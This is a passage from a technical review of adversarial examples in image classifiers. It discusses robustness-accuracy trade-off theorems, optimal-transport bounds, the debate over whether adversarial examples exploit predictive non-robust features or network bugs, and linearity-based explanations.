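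They also acknowledge that the theorem concerns every input a class can produce, while the measurements concern a sample. A calculation with the model of Tsipras and colleagues shows why this difference matters in high dimensions. Suppose we draw 25,000 inputs from each class, with 900 weak features and η = 0.1. The closest two inputs from different classes will be about 3.3 apart in ℓ∞ distance, because two inputs almost always differ a lot in at least one of 900 independent features. That is 16 times the budget of 0.2, whereas the closest pair in CIFAR-10 is only about 7 times the budget apart. So some classifier labels the whole sample correctly under attack, but no classifier has a robust accuracy above 95% on new inputs.

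The same calculation weakens another objection from Yang and colleagues. They point out that the trade-off theorem requires a budget of at least 2η, and that budgets in image experiments are much smaller than the measured separation. But η is the amount by which a weak feature's mean moves with the label, which is 0.1 in the example, and it is largely unrelated to the distance between the closest pair.

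Human vision is a better reason to believe in a gap, but Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. If so, people resemble the classifier that uses only x₁, which is robust but somewhat less accurate than the best non-robust one.

### The lowest possible error under attack

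Even one pair of inputs from different classes that are too close together violates separation. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) instead derived the lowest robust error that any classifier can have on two equally common classes. If two inputs from different classes are no more than 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to their midpoint. The classifier has to give both the same answer there, so it gets one of them wrong.

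The attacker does the most damage by pairing as much of one class with the other as possible. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, gives the largest share m that can be paired this way. A classifier must get at least one of the two inputs in each pair wrong, so the robust error is at least m/2. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier achieves exactly this error.

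For a finite set of images, a standard matching algorithm finds the best pairing. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes and marked every cross-class pair within 2ε of each other. If the algorithm matched 400 images from one class with 400 from the other, every classifier would get at least one image in each matched pair wrong under attack, for an error rate of at least 10% (400 of 4,000).

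They applied the method to classes 3 and 7 in three image datasets: handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, where the two classes are cats and horses. Under ℓ∞ distance the classes were so well separated that the bounds were uninformative, so the main comparison uses ℓ2. Adversarially trained networks made more errors than the bound requires, and the gap grew with the perturbation budget. Adversarial training stopped converging beyond a budget of 3.8 for digits, 4.8 for clothing and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. But according to the bound, the budget needed to reduce every classifier to guessing is much larger on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets, so training did not fail early on CIFAR-10 because the classes were too close together.

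With more than two classes, an attacker may be able to make images from three or more classes coincide. If the attacker can make any two of three equally common images from different classes coincide, but not all three, a classifier that guesses between the two candidates is right half the time. If all three can coincide, guessing is right only a third of the time. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, used such conflicts in a linear program to calculate the best possible accuracy under attack. They found that adversarially trained networks fall much further short of it with many classes than with two.

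All these figures are estimated from samples, so they tend to be too low. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the lowest robust error at a budget of 2η is 5%, but a sample of 50,000 inputs would almost certainly contain no confusable pair and so give an estimate of zero. Yang and colleagues cite estimates of zero for real images at typical budgets as further evidence against a trade-off, but these estimates have the same weakness as the separation measurements.

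The bound is exact when the distribution is known. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) derives the best robust classifier for several one-dimensional distributions, and Bhagoji and colleagues did so for two normal distributions with opposite means. If every feature has independent noise of variance 1 and the attacker can change each feature by up to ε (an ℓ∞ limit), the best attack moves each feature's mean towards zero by ε, or to zero if it is already within ε of zero. The lowest robust error is 1 − Φ(t), where t is the ℓ2 length of the resulting mean vector.

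Suppose one feature has a mean of ±2 and 900 others have means of ±0.1, with the sign given by the label. An adversary who can change each feature by up to 0.1 can shift the means of the 900 weak features to zero, so that they no longer help predict the label.

| Classifier | Error on unmodified inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on unmodified inputs | 0.016% | 14.6% |
| Most accurate under attack (strong feature only) | 2.3% | 2.9% |

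If the attacker has an ℓ2 budget instead, the trade-off disappears, even though the data are the same and the classes still overlap. The best attack then shrinks all the means in the same proportion, so the features keep their relative value and the same classifier is the most accurate at every budget. Bhagoji and colleagues trace the trade-off to a mismatch between how the noise is spread and how the attacker's budget is measured.

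### Simple classifiers and small samples

A trade-off may also reflect the kind of classifier. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, describe a 2019 result by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed a problem in which every linear classifier satisfies

robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1

for some positive γ. As the standard error approaches zero, the robust error has to approach 100%. Nakkiran's explanation was that robustness conflicts with simplicity, and that a more complex classifier could have both.

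A small change to the weak features shows how this can happen. Suppose each of 900 features is exactly +1 or −1 and equals the label with probability 0.55. Their average again has a mean of 0.1y, and its sign is right about 99.87% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.2 defeats this classifier just as before. But a classifier can first round each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1, and then take the average. Rounding removes every perturbation smaller than 1, so this classifier keeps its full accuracy under attack. The rounding step also makes it nonlinear.

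Rounding can't undo a shift in the normally distributed features of Tsipras and colleagues, because a shifted value is as plausible as an unshifted one. Morris and colleagues describe the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as a result about linear classifiers, but its proof covers all classifiers.

The trade-off may also come from having too few examples. An adversarially trained classifier has to meet a stricter requirement with the same training set, and it may misplace the boundary where examples are scarce. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proposes robust self-training for this case. An ordinary classifier labels many extra inputs, and a robust classifier then trains on both the true labels and the generated ones. The extra inputs keep the robust classifier close to the ordinary one where labelled examples are missing.

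Results from trained networks give this explanation some support. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was both accurate and robust on its training images (99.8% standard accuracy and about 93% robust accuracy), but much less so on test images (83.5% and 43.5%). However, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy on handwritten digits when there were few training images but reduced it when there were many. If a shortage of data were the whole explanation, the loss should shrink as the training set grows.

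### How far robustness moves the boundary

Morris and colleagues compare the Bayes classifier with the classifier that has the lowest robust error at budget ε out of all possible classifiers. They assume that there are two classes with continuous densities, and that every point in the space is possible for at least one class. They also assume that near the Bayes boundary, where the two densities are equal, the difference between the densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

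The Hausdorff distance between the two classifiers' regions is the farthest that any point of either region lies from the other. Within any bounded part of the space, this distance is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary has corners, and at most a constant times ε if it is smooth.

A rough calculation in two dimensions shows where the two rates come from. Inputs within about ε of the boundary are vulnerable, so a shorter boundary leaves fewer vulnerable inputs. Cutting back a sharp corner by a distance r shortens the boundary by about r, which protects a share of about εr of the inputs. It also mislabels an area of about r², where the densities differ by about r, and so raises the error rate by about r³. The two effects balance when r is about √ε. If the boundary is a circle, shrinking its radius by r also protects about εr, but it mislabels a strip of width r, which raises the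 error rate by about r². These effects balance when r is about ε, so a smooth boundary moves much less.

The theorem limits the distance between boundaries rather than the loss of accuracy. If the boundary moves by a small distance s, the inputs that change label lie in a strip of width s where the two classes are almost equally likely, so standard accuracy falls only by an amount roughly proportional to s². But the theorem does not guarantee robust accuracy. If most inputs lie close to the Bayes boundary, as in the two-hemisphere example, even the best robust classifier fails on most of them.

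An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε^(1/(d+2)), which is useless in high dimensions. For ε = 0.01 and d = 3,072, it is 0.998 times a constant. The new rates don't depend on the dimension, but for a smooth boundary the constant typically grows in proportion to d. With d = 3,072 and an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.031, d times ε is 95, while no two images in the cube are more than 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance. Unless the rest of the constant is very small, the bound does not restrict the boundary.

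The example with one strong and 900 weak normal features satisfies the theorem's conditions. The Bayes classifier and the robust classifier both have flat boundaries, but an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.1 puts them at an angle of 56 degrees to each other. Each weak feature contributes little, but together they determine most of the direction of the Bayes boundary, and the robust classifier ignores them all.

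Morris and colleagues also prove a version for a classifier fitted to n random examples. It gives the same distances with high probability, but n has to be at least about (1/ε)^(1.5d) if the boundary has corners, and slightly more than (1/ε)^(2d) if it is smooth. For ε = 0.1 and a boundary with corners, that is 10¹⁵ examples in 10 dimensions and 10⁴⁶⁰⁸ in 3,072. They suspect that fewer examples would suffice, but even the number they hope for, roughly (1/ε)^d, is exponential in the dimension. The number is so large because the theorem assumes almost nothing about the shape of the boundary, so the sample has to cover the whole space finely.

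### When the loss remains with unlimited data

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that a fixed loss of standard accuracy can remain however much data there is. Kumano studied a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It takes labelled examples of a new task and then classifies a further input, without any change to its parameters. With enough layers and adversarial training on enough tasks, its robust error approaches the lowest that any classifier could have, so the loss of standard accuracy is not due to a failure of training.

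In each task, the two classes are overlapping normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The attacker can move an input by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε, which is smaller than the length of μ. The most accurate classifier on unmodified inputs adds up the features with weights Σ⁻¹μ. The most accurate one under attack uses weights (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ grows with ε. If the features are independent, a feature with mean μᵢ and variance λᵢ gets the weight μᵢ/λᵢ in the first classifier and μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ) in the second. Increasing τ mainly reduces the weight of features with a very small variance.

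Suppose one feature has a mean of ±2 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of ±0.2 and a variance of 0.01, with the signs set by the class. Both are equally informative, because each mean is two standard deviations from zero. The ordinary classifier gives the second feature ten times the weight of the first to make up for its smaller scale. It is right 99.8% of the time on unperturbed inputs, but its accuracy falls to 23% under attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is more than enough to reverse the second feature. The best robust classifier at that budget has a standard accuracy of 98.1% and a robust accuracy of 93.8%. Even with unlimited data, it could recover the missing 1.7 points of standard accuracy only by giving up some robustness.

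If all the informative features have the same variance, τ changes every weight by the same factor, so the classifier's answers stay the same and it loses no accuracy. Kumano proved that some loss of accuracy remains whenever the informative directions have at least two different variances.

Kumano's theorem is consistent with that of Morris and colleagues. Kumano holds the budget fixed and lets the data grow without limit, whereas Morris and colleagues bound how far the boundary moves as the budget shrinks. As the budget approaches zero, so does τ, and the loss of accuracy disappears.

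Unlike the negative theorems, the positive theorem of Yang and colleagues assumes a gap between classes, with no two inputs of different classes closer than twice the budget. In the models of Tsipras and colleagues and of Kumano, the classes overlap. Overlap alone does not force a trade-off, as the cases of features that can be rounded and features with equal variance show, but it does when the most accurate classifier settles doubtful cases using features that the attacker can reverse. For this to explain the whole loss of 12.6 points on CIFAR-10, about one image in eight would have to be recognisable only by features that a change of 8/255 can reverse.

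## Predictive features that small perturbations can flip

In the models where greater robustness means lower accuracy, the data contain patterns that predict the label but that an attacker can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real photographs also contain such patterns, and that ordinary classifiers are vulnerable because they use them. Training for accuracy doesn't favor a cat's ears over a faint texture that people can't see, as long as both predict "cat". If the network relies on the texture, an attacker can change it and leave the ears alone.

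### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues use the word "feature" for any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they give these definitions:

- A feature is ρ-useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least ρ, for some positive ρ.
- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful if the average is still at least γ after an attacker has made y·f(x + δ) as small as the budget allows for every input, for some positive γ.
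- A feature is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful and its average under attack is negative.

The example of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and 900 weak ones, contains both kinds. The strong feature equals the ±1 label 95% of the time, so its average product with the label is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. An attacker who can shift every value by 0.2 lowers that to 0.70, so the feature is robustly useful. The mean of the 900 weak features, scaled to variance 1, has an average product of 0.95 with the label on normal inputs, which makes it slightly more useful than the strong feature, but the same attack lowers that average to −0.95.

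Ordinary training rewards a feature only for its usefulness, whereas adversarial training discourages a network from relying on features that the attack can reverse.

### A training set that gives some robustness

If vulnerability comes from features in the data, ordinary training should produce a more robust network once the non-robust features are removed from the training set. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a network to select the features.

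1. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image, they recorded the activations of the network's last layer before the output. The network computes its answer from these numbers, so they stand for the features it uses.
3. They picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until it produced nearly the same activations.
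4. They gave the adjusted image the label of the image whose activations it now matched.

The random starting image is unrelated to the label, so anything in it that the adjustment leaves unchanged can't help predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on the adjusted images, without any attacks, and tested it on the normal CIFAR-10 test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1.

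| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, normal images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, normal images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images matched to the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images matched to the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.5% to 48.2%. *Discussion and Author Responses*, by the same team (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), concludes that no part of the standard training recipe can be the whole cause of vulnerability, since the same recipe produces a fairly robust network on these images. Identifying the robust features still required adversarial training in step 1, so the experiment doesn't offer a defence that needs less computation.

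The new network is also much less robust than the adversarially trained one. At a budget of 0.25, a network trained on such a set had 77% robust accuracy on the adjusted images it was trained on, 62% on new images adjusted in the same way, and 48% on normal test images. Part of the gap therefore comes from overfitting and part from the difference between adjusted and normal images.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

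A more surprising experiment uses adversarial examples as training data. Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a wrong class, and added a perturbation of ℓ2 length at most 0.5 that made an ordinary network output that class. They then labelled the perturbed image with that class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like normal photographs with incorrect labels. They trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

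They chose the new labels in two ways. For the random-label set, they drew a class at random for each image. For the shifted-label set, they used the next class in the list, so they labeled every cat "deer" and every bird "cat".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Animals (Restricted ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
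| Perturbed images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A person who learned from the shifted-label set would do worse, because they would call every cat a deer. Every training image labelled "cat" was a bird with a faint perturbation, yet the network recognised many normal cats. It must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps it classify unperturbed photographs.

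This result rules out overfitting, a common explanation for adversarial examples, as the full account. If overfitting were the only cause, an attack would alter patterns that happen to fit the first network's training images but mean nothing on new ones. A second network trained on the altered images would then learn those patterns and fail on normal test images. Engstrom and colleagues conclude from this that the perturbations they tested change patterns that are predictive in their own right.

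A control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports their reading. When they used an adversarially trained network instead of an ordinary one to make the perturbations for the shifted-label set, a new network trained on that set labelled only 5.8% of normal images correctly and gave 65.5% of them the shifted label, because it had learned from the visible content. With the ordinary network's perturbations, the new network labelled 43.7% correctly and gave 16.2% the shifted label.

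The random-label result is weaker evidence than its higher accuracy suggests. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) points out that a small perturbation can also slightly strengthen a robust feature. If the labels are random, the visible content of an image doesn't predict its label, so even this faint robust signal is useful for training. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-label set using only ten provably robust features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images. The same method gave 6.8% on the shifted-label set, which is worse than guessing, because robust features in that set are strongly associated with the wrong label. Robust features can therefore explain part of the 63.3% accuracy from random labels but apparently none of the 43.7% from shifted labels.

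Another objection is that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature is too broad. Suppose one corner pixel is black in every photograph. Adding a large multiple of that pixel's brightness to a robust feature changes nothing on normal images, but lets an attacker reverse the feature by brightening the pixel. The combined feature counts as useful and non-robust, although its useful part is robust. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), another comment by Goh, describes combinations of this kind. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous because every data distribution has non-robust features under it.

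Ilyas and colleagues accept that the definition is too loose but argue that their experiment avoids this problem. If the attack had changed only something like the black pixel, the useful part of the feature would still have indicated the original class. A network trained on the shifted labels would then have learned to associate that part with the wrong class and done poorly on the test set. The evidence for the thesis therefore rests more on the shifted-label experiment than on the formal definitions.

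### Two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues also studied a case they could solve mathematically. It has the same two normally distributed classes that Kumano later used, so the most accurate classifier responds strongly to features with small variance.

Such a classifier in effect measures distance relative to the spread of the data. A change of 0.1 is a full standard deviation for a feature with variance 0.01, but only a tenth of one for a feature with variance 1. Both changes have the same ℓ2 size, so an attacker limited by ℓ2 distance gets far more effect from the first. In this model, non-robust features are the directions in which ℓ2 distance differs from distance relative to the data's spread.

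One theorem calculates the damage. The loss here is the negative log-likelihood, which is large when an input looks untypical of its own class, and a constant C sets how heavily the attacker is penalised for the size of the perturbation. If the features are independent with variances s₁ to s_d, the attack raises the loss, up to a constant factor, by

[C·s₁/(C·s₁ − 1)]² + … + [C·s_d/(C·s_d − 1)]² − d.

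For a fixed total variance, this increase is smallest when all the variances are equal. With C = 2 and two features of variance 1, the increase is 4 + 4 − 2 = 6. With variances of 1.4 and 0.6, it is 2.4 + 36 − 2 = 36.4, nearly all from the feature with the smaller variance. The formula doesn't include the means, so it describes how untypical an attacker can make an input look, not how often the label changes.

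A second theorem describes adversarial training with a small ℓ2 budget. Training still learns the correct means, but it replaces each variance s with a larger one,

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where λ falls as the budget grows. Take the earlier example of a feature with mean 2 and variance 1 alongside one with mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The ordinary classifier gives them weights of 2 and 20. If λ is 10, the learned variances become 1.19 and 0.137, and the weights become 1.7 and 1.5. Adversarial training has cut the weight of the fragile feature by more than 90% while hardly changing the other.

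### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer between networks, which is hard to explain if each network has its own random flaws. Ilyas and colleagues argue that they transfer because non-robust features are properties of the data. Two networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of photograph will tend to learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features misleads both.

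They tested this with five network designs. They trained each on a shifted-label set made with a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on normal images, which indicates how well that design picks up the features the ResNet-50 uses. The designs that scored higher on this test were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally. The sample is small, but shared features would produce this trend.

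The explanation also implies that adversarial examples that *don't* transfer should be useless as training data. In an experiment that bears on this, Nakkiran took an ordinary targeted attack on one network and added the condition that ten other networks, trained the same way from different random starting points, should still give the correct class. He then used both the original and modified attacks to make shifted-label sets, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, and trained new networks on them.

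| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | After training on the set: correct label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The non-transferring examples fooled the attacked network almost every time, but a new network trained on them learned nothing about the class they were aimed at. This failure may look more conclusive than it is, because the added condition pushes the perturbation to strengthen the evidence for the original class, which helps a new network learn the shifted labels instead. Even so, the attack worked on one network without using features that other networks recognise.

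### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran concludes that many adversarial examples are bugs in a particular network, and that an attack's search method determines whether it finds features or bugs. He also built a data set with no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white, with a little noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values near −1 and +1, a simple classifier based on overall brightness withstands ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

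Engstrom and colleagues reply that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because networks without bugs would still use non-robust features. They say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They add that Nakkiran's non-transferring examples strengthen the link between transfer and features. They also cite their finding that networks prefer the non-robust pattern when it conflicts with the visible content. Nakkiran's results with the ordinary ℓ2 attack support this finding, but with the ℓ∞ attack the shifted label won by 40.4% to 23.7%, so the preference depends on the set-up.

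Both kinds exist, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each is. For every network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design and data but different random starting points. To score an attack, they compared the four networks' average output on the original and adversarial images, then divided the difference by the typical difference between normal images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means the perturbation changes the other networks' output about as much as a real change of class would. A score near 0 means it barely affects them, which points to a bug. The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1.

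| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary network: robust accuracy | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1 | Adversarially trained network: robust accuracy | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

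Most successful attacks on the ordinary network exploited bugs at the smallest budget, 1/255, but almost none did at 8/255. The bugs are still there at the larger budget, since any change within 1/255 is also within 8/255, but attacks tend to exploit features instead once the budget is large enough to change them.

The two weaknesses also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low even when its parameters change slightly, reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average ℓ2 change needed to alter the features stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61. This is good evidence that reducing bugs doesn't make the features robust.

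Crawford and colleagues' score relies on agreement between networks of the same design as a sign that a feature belongs to the data. Such networks could also share a flaw, and the score would then count that flaw as a feature. This is less of a concern because low-scoring examples again failed as training data when Crawford and colleagues repeated Nakkiran's experiment. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a rival account of both transfer and the wrong-label experiment, based on how networks store features.

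### Features that help only one kind of training

The experiments so far all trained networks to predict labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features help under three objectives that don't use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image, masked-image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. For each objective, the researchers trained networks on images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, made with the matching procedure of Ilyas and colleagues, and then fitted a linear classifier to the representations the networks had learned.

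Li and colleagues report accuracy as a fraction of what the same method achieves with normal images. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning scored 0.79 with robust features and 0.43 with non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a diffusion model scored 0.86 with robust features and 0.14 with non-robust ones, while ordinary training with labels scored 0.88 and 0.65. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one type of training and compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in the training data so that a network will respond to it.

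The comparison with a backdoor is overstated, because nobody planted the non-robust features and they predict the labels of normal test images. A method that learns without labels may represent the visible object instead of the faint pattern, and in these images the object is unrelated to the label. Still, the results limit the thesis to networks trained to predict labels. They also limit its account of transfer, because training on similar data is not enough to make adversarial examples transfer well between two networks. Li and colleagues found that they transferred well between three different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained with different objectives, even when the design was the same.

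Li and colleagues also questioned the training set meant to give robustness. Under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, ordinary training on its images gave 18.9% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, close to the original 21.9%. Contrastive learning on them gave 0.2% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They infer that robust features alone don't make a network robust, and that some of the vulnerability lies in the model.

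Crawford and colleagues found a similar gap. At 8/255, their adversarially trained network had 61.6% robust accuracy, while a network trained normally on images matched to it had 2.0%. But over 90% of the successful attacks on the second network scored above 0.1, so bugs were not the main reason for the gap. Crawford and colleagues think the matched images still contain non-robust features, because networks build robust features out of many non-robust ones. A network trained normally on those images can then learn the non-robust features without combining them into robust ones. If so, the gap results from a limit of the matching procedure and is only weak evidence about whether robust features would be enough.

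### Medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of 32×32 medical images, with perturbations of up to 4/255. The new networks did much better than guessing on normal test images. They reached 59% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays with two classes. These figures average the accuracy over the classes, so each class counts equally. Random labels allow the leakage that Goh described, so robust features may account for part of the result.

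Mouton and colleagues also compared ordinary and adversarial training. On tissue slides, adversarial training lowered accuracy on normal images from 89% to 76%, but raised it from 25% to 46% on images with blur, noise, compression and similar damage. On retinal scans, it lowered accuracy from 83% to 73% on normal images and raised it from 28% to 61% on damaged ones. Under AutoAttack, the ordinary networks classified almost no images correctly, while the adversarially trained ones kept between 57% and 74% accuracy across the five datasets. The fragile features seem to help only when new images closely resemble the training images. The loss on normal images may overstate the value of these features, since adversarial training is harder and needs more data.

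### When fragile features mislead without an attacker

A useful feature only has to be right on average. In the example with 900 weak features, their mean occasionally points to the wrong class on an unmodified input while the strong feature is right. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one.

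The ordinary network correctly classified 5,002 photographs (10.0%) that the adversarially trained network got wrong, and the reverse was true of 2,140 (4.3%). The 5.7-point difference is the usual loss of accuracy from adversarial training, but this net figure obscures the substantial number of images on which the adversarially trained network does better. Across other designs and budgets, the share that only the adversarially trained network got right ranged from 3.1% to 5.3%.

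Zhang and colleagues attribute these 2,140 errors to non-robust features that contradict the visible object. When they removed fine detail from the photographs, the ordinary network got 31.8% of them right. When they transplanted the fine detail into photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, the ordinary network repeated the original wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases. The detail therefore causes the error only in combination with the rest of its own image.

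The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because the photographs were selected so that the ordinary network was wrong on all 2,140, and any change to its answers could only raise its accuracy. Cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 photographs out of the group and 873 new ones in. The group also varied between networks of different designs, with typically less than 15% of the combined photographs shared. Many of these errors may therefore be borderline cases that depend on the individual network, and fewer may come from misleading features that all networks learn from the data.

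### What training for accuracy leaves out

If the thesis is right, vulnerability results from training for accuracy alone. "Small" and "similar" are human judgements, and the training loss doesn't include them. A change that reverses a non-robust feature looks insignificant to a person, but it removes real evidence about the label. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a human phenomenon and argue that robustness requires building human preferences into training. By the same reasoning, an explanation of a network's decision that is limited to what people can see will leave out part of what the network used.

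None of this proves that robust classifiers don't exist. Ilyas and colleagues give an example with two features in which many classifiers are perfectly accurate. Ordinary training finds one that relies partly on the fragile feature, so a small change can fool it. Adversarial training finds one that ignores that feature and is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, ignoring the fragile features reduces accuracy because the strong one is sometimes wrong. The wrong-label experiments show that photographs contain predictive patterns that small perturbations can reverse, but they can't show which of the two cases photographs resemble.

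## Vulnerability that comes from the network rather than the data

If a classifier exists that is both accurate and robust on a set of data, but training produces a fragile one, then the network or the training method must be the cause. The oldest explanation of this kind concerns the weighted sums that networks are built from.

### Many small changes that add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and answers by the sign of the total. An attacker who may change every value by ε can choose the direction of each change so that all of them push the total the same way. The total then shifts by

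ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

where w₁ to wₙ are the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this as the cause of adversarial examples in 2014, and their single-step attack follows from it.

Suppose an image has 3,072 values and every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. Changing each value by 0.031, with the same sign as its weight, shifts the weighted sum by 0.031 × 3,072 × 0.02 = 1.9. If the signs are random instead, the changes mostly cancel and typically shift the sum by 0.034, which is 55 times less. With weights of the same size, a 224×224 colour image would allow a shift of 93.

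However, the shift does not always grow with the number of values. Copying pixels, as in the enlarged digits, gives the attacker no advantage because a classifier can divide its weights among the copies. The argument applies mainly to classifiers that add up weak evidence from many values, like the bright-or-dark classifier. Training for accuracy often encourages classifiers to do this.

Many neural networks are linear in pieces. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between these two cases, the network behaves like one weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this makes networks linear enough for the same attack to work. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli object in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) that attacks with many small steps work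 better than a single step, which suggests that the curvature of the network's output also matters.

### Networks with random weights

For a linear function with random weights, the distance from an input to the decision boundary is typically the input's length divided by √d, where d is the number of input values. For d = 3,072, that is 1.8% of the length. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that much the same is true of ReLU networks with random weights. Amit Daniely and Hadas Shacham had shown this a year earlier for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before.

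The proof considers an input of length √d.

1. The network's output is at most a constant and its gradient is at least a constant. Both constants depend on the number of layers but not on d. If the gradient stayed the same, a step of constant length would bring the output to zero.
2. The gradient changes whenever a neuron switches on or off. Bartlett and colleagues split this change into one part per layer and show that each part is small throughout a large ball around the input.
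3. A step along the gradient therefore flips the sign of the output. With probability at least 1 − δ, its length relative to the input is at most a constant times √(log(1/δ)/d).

The theorem assumes independent, normally distributed weights, a fixed number of layers, and layers whose widths do not differ too extremely. It assumes nothing about the data except that the input is not zero and does not depend on the weights. In the proof, the narrowest layer must have at least (C·ℓ·log D)^(240ℓ) neurons, up to a further factor, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, D is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. Even with C = 1 and one hidden layer, a largest width of 3,072 would require about 10²¹⁷ neurons in the narrowest layer. The theorem describes what happens as networks grow without limit, and the evidence for networks of ordinary size comes from experiments.

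Very deep random networks can be an exception. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the number of layers grows fast enough with d, the network may compute a nearly constant function, which rules out adversarial examples.

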